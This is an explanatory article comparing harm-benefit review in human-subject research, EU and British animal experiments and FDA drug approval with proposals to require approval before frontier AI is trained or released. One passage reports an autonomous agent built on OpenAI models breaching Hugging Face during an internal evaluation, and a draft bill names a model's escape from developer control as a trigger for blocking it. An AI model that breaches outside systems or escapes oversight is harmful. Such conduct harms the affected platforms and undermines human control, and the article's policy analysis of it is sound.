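# Harm-benefit review before frontier AI is trained or released, and what review forms leave out

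## What review before approval is, and where an analysis can go missing

A harm-benefit analysis compares the expected harms and benefits of a proposed activity to decide whether it may go ahead. In several fields, this analysis is part of a pre-approval review, which an activity must pass before it can start. Scientists need such approval to experiment on animals, doctors need it to run studies on patients, and companies need it to sell a new medicine. Since 2023, many proposals would extend the requirement to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers would need approval before training a model or before releasing it outside the company.

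The review body is whoever makes the decision or advises on it. It may be a regulator, a company board, an outside evaluator or an ethics committee. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) approves research on people. An animal ethics committee does the equivalent work for animal experiments, though its name and powers differ by country.

In decision theory, an expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion accident counts as a loss of $1 million. Review bodies often lack the figures to calculate this. *Harm-benefit analysis*, guidance from the British animal-welfare charity RSPCA, treats weighing harms against benefits as a matter of judgement, open to dispute and likely to change with social attitudes. It warns that people often underplay harms to animals and exaggerate benefits, and that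 benefits are hard to predict when a project is one step in long work on a disease. The harms of frontier AI may be no easier to estimate. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the US system of drug licensing would suit AI. It lists "Knightian uncertainty", where nobody can put a defensible probability on an outcome, among the ways the system fits AI poorly.

The harms also depend on how people carry out the activity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejects the comparison of AI development to a throw of dice, because developers' choices about training, testing and safeguards change the odds of disaster. Even if he is too confident that the right choices can make the risks "very small", a review body has to judge a project together with its precautions, and can improve the balance of harm and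 benefit by insisting on better ones.

Approval does not always involve weighing harms against benefits. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime that combines minimum requirements for experiments with a government licence that depends, wholly or partly, on those experiments. Their definition does not mention benefits. In an earlier essay, from June 2026, Amodei took aviation as his model and argued that frontier models should go through technical testing and audits, and that authorities should block or reverse a release that falls short of high safety standards. Such a standard sets a limit on harm and can leave usefulness out of the decision. A regulator that weighs both might approve a riskier model because it would do a great deal of good, or reject a fairly safe one because it offers almost no benefit.

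### Permission, as against notice, disclosure, testing and audit

Several other duties require a developer to inform the government or the public, but not to wait for anyone's consent. Under a duty to notify, the developer tells an authority something and carries on. The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Disclosure gives information to a wider audience. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) presents a bill with transparency requirements for how developers build, train and deploy their models. People alarmed by such a disclosure could protest, but they could not block the model.

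Voluntary testing gives officials early access to a model if the developer agrees, and the developer still decides when to launch it. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* describes this arrangement in the US order of June 2026. A later audit examines conduct that has already begun.

Compulsory testing comes closer to approval, but it amounts to approval only if a bad result keeps the model off the market. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would force developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Yet the programme's stated purposes in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) are to give Congress data and lessons for federal oversight.

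A power to stop a model is different from review before approval, though a headline about "blocking" models could describe either. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill's blocking power. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, with more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the developer could proceed until the judge agreed.

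Under an approval requirement, the developer must wait until the authority says yes. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework of this kind. AI companies would need a public charter to operate, and their high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities and then receive federal approval before release. No one has introduced the framework as a bill.

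A missing analysis favours the developer if the government can only step in to stop training or release, because officials then have to make the case that the model is dangerous. If the developer needs permission first, the same gap should delay the application, as long as someone notices it.

### Four places where an analysis can drop out

A pre-approval review starts from a rule (a statute, a regulation or a company's own policy) that sets the question the review body must decide. A review form, which can be a questionnaire, a template or a bare list of required contents, then fixes what the applicant must tell the reviewers. For an AI model, the applicant might submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The submission might instead resemble a system card, the report that a developer publishes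 with a model on its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The reviewers deliberate, and may question the applicant, then either refuse approval or grant it, often with conditions.

An analysis can be missing from the rule, the form, the answer or the deliberation, and a hypothetical case shows why the location matters. A company wants to release a chemistry model that plans the synthesis of new compounds. The model would help drug researchers, but it might also help a poisoner. The decision depends heavily on how much of the benefit would remain, and how much of the danger would be removed, if only vetted laboratories could use the model. The panel approves a general release without making that comparison.

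The law itself may exclude an analysis. For example, it might tell the panel to approve a release if its benefits justify its harms, but allow the panel to consider only evidence about the release the company has proposed. If a member brings up a narrower release, the agency's lawyers say the panel can't consider it. Only the legislature can fix this. An extra question on the form would not help, because the company could decline to answer it and the panel could not hold the refusal against the company.

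An analysis can also go missing because of the agency's form. The law may require a comparison of harms and benefits, but the form might have forty questions about capabilities and tests and a single box for benefits. A company could then fill in everything truthfully without making the comparison. The agency can fix this by rewriting the form, without new legislation.

The analysis can also go missing in the company's answer. In another version, the form does contain the question, and the company replies that it considered a restricted release and found it unsuitable, but gives no estimate. The agency then needs staff who send back incomplete applications, penalties for misleading ones, or an outside evaluator who makes the comparison independently, because rewording the form would achieve little.

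Finally, an analysis can go missing in the panel's deliberation. The company may supply a careful estimate, in an annex, that vetted laboratories account for most of the expected benefit. The panel may then discuss only the wording of the user agreement and vote to approve without discussing the estimate. More paperwork could make this worse by making the annex easier to overlook. The remedies concern who sits on the panel, how long they have, and whether they must give written reasons that address the comparison. The RSPCA recommends including people with a variety of perspectives, some of whom have no vested interest in the outcome.

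The comparison is a required analysis in all four versions. In the last three, the rule explicitly requires it. In the first, it is required only because the panel can hardly judge the harms of a general release justified without knowing whether a narrower one would bring nearly the same benefit at less risk. A review can therefore comply fully with the law and still lack an analysis needed to make the judgement.

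Answers can also be missing because nobody yet knows how to produce them, which enforcement cannot fix. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a blueprint for a federal framework, objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods and documents that do not yet exist. An applicant facing such a requirement can only improvise or leave a blank until research provides what is missing.

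Bad faith is harder to design against. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks who would decide what a mandatory risk report must contain and whether it is good enough, and doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't easily game. This is a commentator's concern rather than a measured result, but it points to a limit on what a form can do alone.

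The four places also require different evidence. A blank form shows what the agency asked for, and a completed application shows what the applicant supplied. Minutes, written reasons or an observer in the room can show what the reviewers used, though even minutes leave things out. A gap at one step can also be filled later, since a reviewer can call the applicant and ask for a comparison that the form omitted.

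### When in a model's life a developer could need approval

New medicines are approved before they go on sale, but a frontier model can do harm well before its release, and proposals for review now cover earlier stages too. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on Amodei's November essay, reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments when a developer starts to train a new frontier model, starts to use it internally, and makes it generally available. Authorities could block any of these steps if the risk to society were unacceptable.

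**Before a large training run.** Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the internal numbers its behaviour depends on. Before it starts, there is no model to test. Reviewers would have to forecast capabilities from earlier or smaller models, and could examine only what already exists, such as the plan for the run and the security of the computers. Anthropic's reasons for delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks were of this kind, according to Mynavi News. It wanted stronger protection for the weights and better alignment, meaning a closer match between the model's behaviour and its developer's intentions.

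The rule also needs a trigger that officials can check at this stage. A computation threshold could work, because a developer can estimate the computation in advance. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives a threshold of 10^26 operations for the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. The AI Kill Switch Act uses a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but it covers an operator that offers the system to others only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which is impossible before the system's release.

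A review held only before release would miss a model's internal use, since staff may work with a finished model long before customers see it and may use it to build its successor. Amodei proposes a waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days, which the responsible authority could extend, before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports the same proposal alongside objections from critics who want a ban. A waiting period gives people time to study the model, but it counts as approval only if someone must consent at the end of it.

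A harm-benefit analysis can be missing before a model is tested with access to real systems, even though tests meant to reveal danger can also cause it. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The breach began in an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave). Under those definitions, the bill appears not to cover the Hugging Face breach. Because the omission is in the bill itself,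 no reporting form drawn up under it could add the missing review before testing.

Before release, reviewers have a finished model, test results and a plan for who will use it, so they can say more about both benefits and harms than they could before training. But the developer has already spent the money and taken the risks of training and internal use. The form of release also matters, because a company can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers but cannot recall copies of weights that it has published.

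**After a major change.** If a developer retrains a released model, connects it to new tools or lifts a restriction, the earlier approval rests on tests of a different system. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation fits frontier AI poorly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and activities are spread across many actors. Both problems make it hard to say which changes need a new review and who must apply for it. A fixed renewal date does not settle this, because a model could change many times before that date. The charters in Jayapal's framework, for example, would need reapproval every ten years.

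### US federal law in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, no US federal law appears to require developers to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model, judging by what was still voluntary or pending. That day, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September as voluntary, and reported no clear consensus in Congress on what final legislation might contain. Four days earlier, Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) said that AI legislation had largely stalled. One of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors was still reworking it, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The SAFE AI Act was only an outline when the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced it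 on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline included an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A Senate draft, reported in September in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), also centred on a power to block. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to legislate, but any bill would still have to get past a president who favours industry self-policing.

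## How established review bodies weigh harm against benefit

Reviewers of human studies, animal experiments and new medicines must all conclude that the benefits are worth the harms before giving approval, but the rules differ on whose harms count and how far into the future reviewers may look.

### Studies on people

US federal departments share a policy on research with human subjects, called the Common Rule. Under the version that the US Department of Health and Human Services applies (HHS, 2021), an institutional review board checks a study against a list of criteria before approving it. Researchers must first minimise the risks through sound design and, where appropriate, by using procedures that patients are already undergoing for their own care. The board must then find the remaining risks "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects" and to the importance of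 the knowledge the study is likely to yield (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)).

The words "if any" allow a board to approve a study that doesn't benefit its participants, provided the knowledge is important enough. The board considers only the risks and benefits that the study itself adds. If cancer patients in a trial would have had chemotherapy anyway, the board leaves out the risks of the chemotherapy and weighs the extra biopsies and scans against what doctors would learn from them. The rule contains no scale or formula for this comparison.

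The rule limits how far ahead the board looks for risks, but not for benefits. Members should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they are responsible for, and the rule gives effects on public policy as an example. If psychologists study which messages best change people's minds about vaccines, the board can count the importance of what health campaigners may learn in the study's favor. It is not supposed to count against the study that a propagandist might use the same findings, even if its members think that likely.

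The case for the limit is that a board has little basis for predicting politics, and without the limit its members could block research because they dislike where the findings might lead. But the limit leaves a gap in the rule. If a legislature copied the clause into a law on AI, reviewers might have to ignore much of what worries people about frontier models, because the harm would come from what other people later did with them.

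A favourable balance is not sufficient for approval. Researchers must also select participants fairly and normally obtain their consent. A review board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are nonscientific and one with no other tie to the institution. A study that goes to a full meeting needs the votes of a majority of those present. The board must give the researcher written reasons when it refuses a study but not when it approves one, so a researcher whose study is approved may never learn whether the members compared risk with benefit or only corrected the consent form.

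### Animal experiments in the European Union

Animals can't consent, so reviewers of animal research have to rely more on comparing harm with benefit. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) bars a project from starting until the responsible authority has evaluated it favourably. Under Article 38, the authority must assess the project's objectives and predicted scientific benefits, assign a severity class to the procedures, and check compliance with the 3Rs (replacing animals, reducing their number and refining methods to lessen suffering). It must also carry out a harm-benefit analysis, taking ethical considerations into account, to decide whether the animals' suffering, pain and distress are justified by the expected outcome, which "may ultimately benefit human beings, animals or the environment".

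The required contents of the application do not fully match this task. Article 37 requires a project proposal, a non-technical summary and the information listed in Annex VI, which mostly concerns the animals and what will happen to them, such as the planned pain relief and the proposed severity class. The requirement to state predicted benefits comes from Article 43, which covers the summary. National governments may waive the summary for some routine projects, including tests required by other regulations, but the authority must still do the harm-benefit analysis. It then has to find the benefits in the project proposal, and Article 37 does not specify what the proposal must contain.

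The directive's list of expertise has the same emphasis. The authority must consider expertise in the scientific field, experimental design, veterinary practice and animal care. It may consult an ethicist or a specialist in the disease concerned, but the list includes neither.

If a project uses primates or severe procedures, the authority must check the predictions afterwards by assessing how much harm the animals suffered and whether the project met its objectives. A project can meet its objectives without delivering a benefit, as when a team identifies the gene it was looking for but no patient is ever better off. An authorisation can last five years. The directive requires a new evaluation for changes that may make things worse for the animals, but not if the expected benefit collapses halfway through because another team has published the answer.

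### The British process

Britain added the directive's analysis to its law in 2013. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit's *The Harm–Benefit Analysis Process* (2015) describes how the Home Office carried it out. An applicant could discuss an early idea or a draft with a government inspector, who was a vet or a doctor. The institution's animal welfare and ethical review body then considered the project before it went to the Home Office as a formal application. The inspector returned incomplete applications, performed the analysis on complete ones, and recommended granting or refusing a licence. Refusal at this stage was unusual because applicants had generally withdrawn or rewritten hopeless proposals by then. A count of refusals would miss those cases and make the review look more lenient than it was.

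Inspectors usually found gaps in how applicants described both benefits and harms. Some applicants made unrealistic claims for their project or failed to connect the benefits with its objectives. Others gave no information about their track record, or described the procedures too vaguely for anyone to estimate the harm to individual animals.

To assess harm, the inspector started from the severity class of each protocol: mild, moderate, severe, or non-recovery, where the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic. The class reflects the worst that any one animal is likely to experience. A study in which two mice in a hundred suffer severely therefore has the same label as one in which all of them do, so the inspector also considered how many animals would reach that level and for how long. The inspector took life in a cage into account as well. The Animals in Science Committee's *Review of harm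 benefit analysis in the use of animals in research* (2020), advice from an independent public body to the local review bodies, warns against assuming that animals get used to a repeated procedure, because there is rarely evidence that they do and they may become more sensitive.

Applicants had to name a specific benefit, such as learning how a tumour's blood supply develops, because "cancer research" was too general. The inspector considered who would gain from it, how many, and when. The inspector judged the benefit's importance separately from its likelihood, which depended on factors such as the suitability of the animal model, the study design and the available resources. The unit's example of an important and likely benefit is a treatment for a common fatal condition in children, being developed by a world-leading expert who has taken earlier candidates into clinical trials. Her record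 is evidence that she may succeed, but the example includes no probability of success, and an inspector who relies on reputation may underrate a newcomer with an equally good design.

The inspector wrote an overall judgement of the harm and of the benefit, without giving either a number, then recorded why one outweighed the other, for approvals as well as refusals. Whatever the benefit, a project could not test cosmetics or develop offensive weapons, and licences prohibited procedures that might cause severe, lasting pain that nobody could relieve.

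### New medicines in the United States

A drug regulator has an easier task than an animal ethics committee because trials on patients have already measured some of the benefit by the time a company applies to sell a drug. US law requires a new drug to be safe and effective for the uses on its label. Since every drug can have adverse effects, the Food and Drug Administration's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks.

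The agency's reviewers set out their reasoning in a table. Clinical Leader (2022), a trade publication, described the table's four main rows when the guidance was still a draft. *Benefit risk assessments for new drug and biological products*, an article from Prometrika, a company that serves drug developers, also shows the closing row. The entries below are for an invented drug for a fatal lung disease.

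| Dimension | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Patients lose lung function over about five years; few long-term records exist | Serious and eventually fatal |
| Current treatment options | One older drug, which 40% of patients cannot tolerate | Many patients have no treatment |
| Benefit | Slower loss of lung function in a one-year trial; effect on survival unknown | Worthwhile, though it may not last |
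| Risk and risk management | Liver injury in 2% of patients; the trial was too small to reveal rarer harms | Serious, but monthly blood tests should catch most cases early |
| Conclusions regarding benefit-risk | | Approve for patients who cannot take the older drug, with a warning and a follow-up study |

The first two rows affect how much risk the agency will accept. It might refuse a drug that injured the liver just as often but treated mild hay fever, because patients would have safer choices. The FDA is also likely to accept less risk in a preventive medicine for healthy people.

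In the fourth row, the agency can change the proposal as well as judge it. If the benefits outweigh the risks for only some patients, it can restrict the approved use to that group. It can also add warnings and require further studies. In the invented case, the agency approves the drug for some patients when it might otherwise have refused it entirely.

The FDA sometimes counts harm to people other than the patients a drug is meant for. For opioid painkillers, it considers misuse, overdose and accidental exposure among others who might get hold of the drug. For vaccines and treatments for infectious diseases, it considers transmission. An institutional review board that ignores long-range effects would leave out some of these harms. Because the FDA considers the whole population, however, it may refuse a drug whose overall risks look too high, even though some patients would knowingly accept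 them.

Congress required the agency to adopt a structured framework but specified that the framework would not change the criteria for approval. The table organises the evidence and leaves the final judgement to the reviewers, so two reviewers could fill in the first four rows identically and still disagree in the fifth.

### Methods of comparison

In animal research, where the benefit is usually harder to establish, several researchers have tried to make the comparison more systematic. *Current concepts of Harm–Benefit Analysis of Animal Experiments* (Brønstad, Newcomer and colleagues, 2016) reviews their methods for AALAS and FELASA, the American and European organizations for laboratory animal science. It credits the first practical method to the British zoologist Patrick Bateson, who published it in 1986. The simplest version of his method is a square with harm on one axis and benefit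 on the other. Reviewers should approve a project with little harm and much benefit, and reject one with much harm and little benefit. The square is less helpful when both are high or both are low.

The Bateson cube has three axes: the animals' suffering, the quality of the research, and the likely benefit. Because quality has its own axis, a committee can refuse a sloppy study however important its subject. If quality mattered only through the chance of success, a large enough benefit could make up for a sloppy design. Brønstad and colleagues found the cube good for explaining the idea of weighing harm against benefit but hard to apply to difficult cases, because it has no clear rules for placing a project on each axis.

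Stafleu and colleagues devised formulas that produce scores for harm and benefit. Critics object that mathematical models like these give a false impression of accuracy. The animal-welfare scientist David Mellor used letters instead, from O for the least harm to X for the most. The worst effect on the animals in any one area sets the overall grade, so good housing can't offset a painful operation. Indirect benefits can justify grade A harm, but anything worse needs a direct benefit.

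The AALAS-FELASA group then combined parts of these methods into its own. *Recommendations for Addressing Harm–Benefit Analysis and Implementation in Ethical Evaluation* (Laber, Newcomer and colleagues, 2016) sets out the group's method as a procedure with two tables. The headings of the first table are the harms, which a committee classifies by five basic welfare needs: food and water, comfort, health, normal behaviour, and freedom from fear. The headings of the second are the benefits, which may be to human or animal health, knowledge, safety or the environment.

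The committee next works through 13 factors that affect how serious the harm is, including the species and number of animals, the intensity and duration of the harm, the share of animals that experience the worst of it, and the competence of the staff. For each one, it notes what aggravates the harm and what mitigates it, then chooses a colour between white and crimson. Dogs living together in pens with outdoor access would score white for housing, while an animal alone in a small metabolic cage would score crimson.

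Eight factors cover the benefit, including the importance of the outcome, the quality of the design, the chance of success and the plan for publishing the results. The group included Bateson's third axis in these factors. Each factor can also have a colour, but has no columns for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.

Finally, the committee looks at both tables together and approves the project, rejects it or asks for changes. If the harm is intense and the benefit minimal, it should reject the project or find ways to reduce the harm. It does not add up the colours, and one factor can decide the case. The group avoided numbers so that committees would not decide by calculation. It also left out green, because it thinks animal experiments always raise ethical concerns. It recommends that committees decide by consensus rather than by vote.

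The tables list the factors members must consider, and members decide how much each one matters without scoring it. A blank row makes a missing analysis easy to see, but a committee could still fill every row with a token phrase.

Laber and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes time, and suggest sorting projects with a simplified Bateson square first. They also say committees might sometimes reduce or waive the analysis for projects with uncertain benefits and less than severe harm, which may be most animal experiments. An authority in the EU could shorten the analysis, since the level of detail can vary with the type of project under the directive, but it could not skip the analysis altogether under Article 38. A committee that waived the analysis could also approve many mildly harmful projects without checking whether any of them had a clear benefit.

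### A worked example

Numbers make some of the disagreement about scores easier to follow. Suppose a laboratory wants to test a treatment on animals. Success would bring 100 units of benefit, failure would bring none, and the animals would suffer 40 units of harm either way.

Expected benefit = probability of success × size of benefit

If the chance of success is 59%, the expected benefit is 0.59 × 100 = 59. That is more than 40, so the committee approves. At a 30% chance, the expected benefit is 30 and the committee refuses. The threshold is a 40% chance, so if the committee can only estimate the chance as somewhere between 30% and 59%, it can't tell whether to approve.

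The example assumes that the committee can measure animal suffering and human benefit in the same units and knows the probability of the benefit. It treats the harm as certain and the benefit as all or nothing, though a failed experiment can still teach something and a procedure can go worse than planned. It also assumes that any surplus is enough for approval and that only the average matters. A 1% chance of a benefit of 5,900 units would have the same expected value of 59, but many people would hesitate to inflict harm that is certain for such an unlikely benefit.

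The calculation also compares the animal experiment only with doing nothing. Suppose a study on cultured cells had a 30% chance of delivering the same benefit, with no animal suffering. It would come out 30 units ahead, compared with 19 (59 minus 40) for the animal experiment. A review that omits such alternatives can therefore approve the wrong project even if its arithmetic is correct. The 3Rs require reviewers to look for them, and the FDA's row on current treatments serves a related purpose.

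### Objections and replies

The least realistic of these assumptions is that harm and benefit share a unit. Animals bear the harm as pain and distress, while the benefit may be a longer life for a patient or a new fact for a biologist. Laber and colleagues concede that no such unit exists, and conclude that decisions will depend on the consciences and values of the people making them. A sceptic could object that what the committee calls an analysis is then only a preference.

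One reply is that many comparisons don't need a unit. A committee can reject an agonising experiment that would only repeat a settled result without measuring the suffering precisely. Its decisions also show roughly how it values harm. If it approves the project above at a 59% chance of benefit and refuses an otherwise identical one at 30%, it has valued the harm at somewhere between 30 and 59 units of benefit, even if nobody wrote down a number. If it then refuses a milder project with a better chance of the same benefit, its members need to explain the inconsistency. The British inspectorate did something similar informally, through case discussions, second opinions and review panels.

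But past decisions are only a rough guide. Brønstad and colleagues give the example of pregnancy tests on rabbits, which were useful 75 years earlier but became indefensible once cheap kits were available. They also cite evidence that attitudes influence experts' views of risk and benefit, though less than they influence the public's. They recommend a committee with varied interests and skills, which can reduce this bias but not remove it. The reply therefore works best for clear cases and for catching inconsistency. In a close case, a different committee could reasonably reach the opposite answer.

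Nobody can reliably predict the benefits of basic research. Studies of the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, led to a treatment for type 2 diabetes, which the British unit cites as a benefit outside the field under study. A committee that demanded a forecast of medical use might have rejected such work. In the worked example, if the committee can't tell whether the chance of success is 5% or 50%, the expected benefit could be anywhere from 5 to 50, so the committee can't tell whether it exceeds the harm of 40.

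Defenders of the analysis have several answers. Laber and colleagues take likelihood of success to mean the soundness of the hypothesis, methods and team, which reviewers can examine. They leave out the uncertainty inherent in basic research. The British unit rated basic research highly if it addressed a gap in knowledge and was likely to help develop diagnoses or treatments. Some scientists told the AALAS-FELASA group that public funding awarded after expert review should be enough to prove benefit. The group accepted such review as useful evidence but pointed out that funders may not have considered the harm to the animals.

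Defenders also cite the long record of basic research that later proved useful. That record supports basic research as a whole, but it is little help in judging whether a particular project is worth its harm. The famous successes are also a selected sample, since few people remember the venom studies that led nowhere. Brønstad and colleagues themselves hold that historical success is not enough to justify continued animal use.

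The ethicists Matthias Eggel and Herwig Grimm have proposed that reviewers weigh harm against the knowledge an experiment can be expected to produce, instead of its eventual benefit to society. Knowledge is closer to what a researcher can promise, and applicants would have less reason to promise cures. Reviewers can check whether a design can answer its question, and can find out at the end of the project whether it did. The directive's retrospective assessments already suit this approach because they look at objectives.

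Existing law partly accommodates the proposal. The Common Rule already counts the importance of knowledge alongside benefits to participants. Under the directive, reviewers compare harm with the "expected outcome", and the words "may ultimately benefit" leave room for distant and uncertain benefits. British law is less accommodating because, according to the regulation unit, the weighing must include the expected benefit to people, animals or the environment.

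Under the proposal, a committee still has to decide whether the knowledge is important enough to justify the harm, because almost any competent experiment produces some knowledge. If it judges importance by likely medical use, it faces the old forecasting problem again. If it judges by scientific interest alone, it has to explain why satisfying researchers' curiosity is worth an animal's pain. The proposal is also harder to apply outside research. An experiment's immediate product is knowledge, but people will use a licensed drug or a released AI model, so reviewers have to estimate the effects of that use.

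## The arguments for and against approval before AI training or release

Proposals to make AI developers wait for approval mostly borrow from the regulation of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants. They differ on what developers would have to show and when, and few would have reviewers consider the model's benefits.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

In 2023 several witnesses told the US Senate that AI developers should need a licence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted a body like the FDA that "evaluates large-scale deployment, balancing risks and benefit", as Carpenter and Ezell record. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who supported licences that depend on risk assessments before deployment, and Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, who wanted a licensing regime with guarantees of security. Of these three proposals, only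 Marcus's includes benefits.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made one of the fullest early arguments for regulating frontier models differently from other software. It gave three reasons: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a deployed model reliably safe, and capabilities spread quickly once a model exists. It proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Most later proposals are more detailed versions of this plan.

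### What approval depends on in drug regulation

Carpenter and Ezell complain that people recommended an "FDA-like" regime through vague metaphors, without working out why the FDA's system works. They think its core is the link between compulsory testing and a veto. The threat of refusal can improve even the products that the agency approves. It gives the agency power over how companies test, because a company with poor tests can't sell its drug. Companies also test more, since the agency probably demands stronger evidence than they would demand of themselves. And because a drug company earns most from its newest products, it will soon need the agency's approval again and has reason to keep its trust.

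The drug approval system works under conditions that the industry largely meets. The agency regulates an identifiable molecule and knows which firm is responsible for it. Researchers know most of the possible harms, such as liver damage, and trials are often large enough to estimate their frequency. Companies must register a drug before testing it on people, so officials know about the tests. Selling a new medicine secretly is hard, partly because insurers pay only for products on their lists. The industry also has few enough firms for the agency to watch.

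Frontier AI partly meets some of these conditions. A few well-known companies train the largest models, and the training requires data centres that are hard to hide. But Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles: rigorous tests and restrictions are hard to enforce, and catastrophic risk has no well-established indicators.

Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. US drug law began in 1906 by letting regulators remove products already on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. AI regulators might likewise start with lighter rules and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell admit that a slow approach is safe only if society can recover from early mistakes, which may not be true for the worst risks.

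### A list of requirements to meet

Salvador draws mainly on aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new type of aircraft after the manufacturer shows, test by test, that the design meets federal requirements. He proposes a new agency that would do the same for any model whose developer plans to use more than 10^26 operations in training.

The developer would first discuss its design with the agency and report how much computation it planned to use. A board of officials and independent experts would then examine an application for permission to train, which has five parts:

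- the model's design, training data and planned deployment
- a timeline for the training, with the number of operations
- predictions of the model's performance at set points during training, with a margin of error
- safety measures strong enough for a somewhat more capable model than the developer expects
- the security of every place where the developer trains or stores the model

The agency would examine the predictions most closely. Suppose a developer predicts that, halfway through training, its model will correctly answer 40% to 50% of a set of difficult virology questions, but the model correctly answers 70%. The developer evidently understands its project less well than it claimed, and the agency could pause the run. Guessing high to avoid a pause would have meant paying for stronger safeguards than the developer needed, so it has an incentive to forecast accurately.

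During training, the agency and the developer would draw up the "certification basis", a list of everything the developer must show before release, with an experiment for each item. The developer would then run the experiments, and the agency would check the results. A model that met every requirement would receive a card stating how the developer may deploy it and which safeguards must stay in place.

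With a list of hazards, developers know in advance what they must prove, and officials have less room for favouritism. But the list covers only the hazards that someone thought to include. Salvador considers the demonstration of safety perhaps the most troubling part of his scheme, because nobody may be able to write a complete list for such new risks or design a convincing experiment for each item. In support of the method, he cites US commercial aviation, which has had two deaths since 2010 with more than ten million flights a year. But aviation regulators built up their requirements over decades, partly by investigating crashes, so this record is weaker evidence for a first list in a young field.

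### From notifying training runs to approving them

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes introducing approval gradually. At first, developers would only notify the government of a planned frontier training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case, covering expected capabilities, information security and plans for testing. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The run should not go ahead unless the regulator is confident that the risks are low enough. Rules on release would develop in parallel, with developers first sharing test results and eventually needing permission.

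Officials would gain experience at each stage. They would learn how many training runs there are from notices, and what developers can predict from risk assessments. But Belfield ties stricter stages to rising capabilities and risks, and a company can always argue that the risks haven't risen enough yet. A legislature that wanted the final stage would probably have to write the trigger for it into the original law.

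### Compulsory vetting before release

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for an independent evaluation before a frontier model's launch to answer one question: "Is this model safe to release?" A model that failed could not be released to the public. Decisions to block a model would have time limits and be reversible where possible. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first.

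Sexton's main argument compares vetting with the US government's existing power to stop a model through export controls, which it used in June 2026 without a systematic evaluation. He argues that a published process would be fairer and more predictable than decisions that may depend on a company's relationship with the White House. This is a good reason to replace improvised decisions with a procedure, but a weaker reason to make every frontier model go through one, because Congress could instead restrict the government's power to make such decisions.

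Sexton suggests two possible review bodies and acknowledges faults in both. The first is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body with a $15 million budget that he wants Congress to raise to at least $100 million a year. It could easily use classified information but would be open to political pressure. The second is a group of government-licensed private auditors. They might be better protected from politics, but the developers they audit would pay them, and they could end up approving models without real scrutiny. He also objects that two House proposals that rely on such auditors never require anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model.

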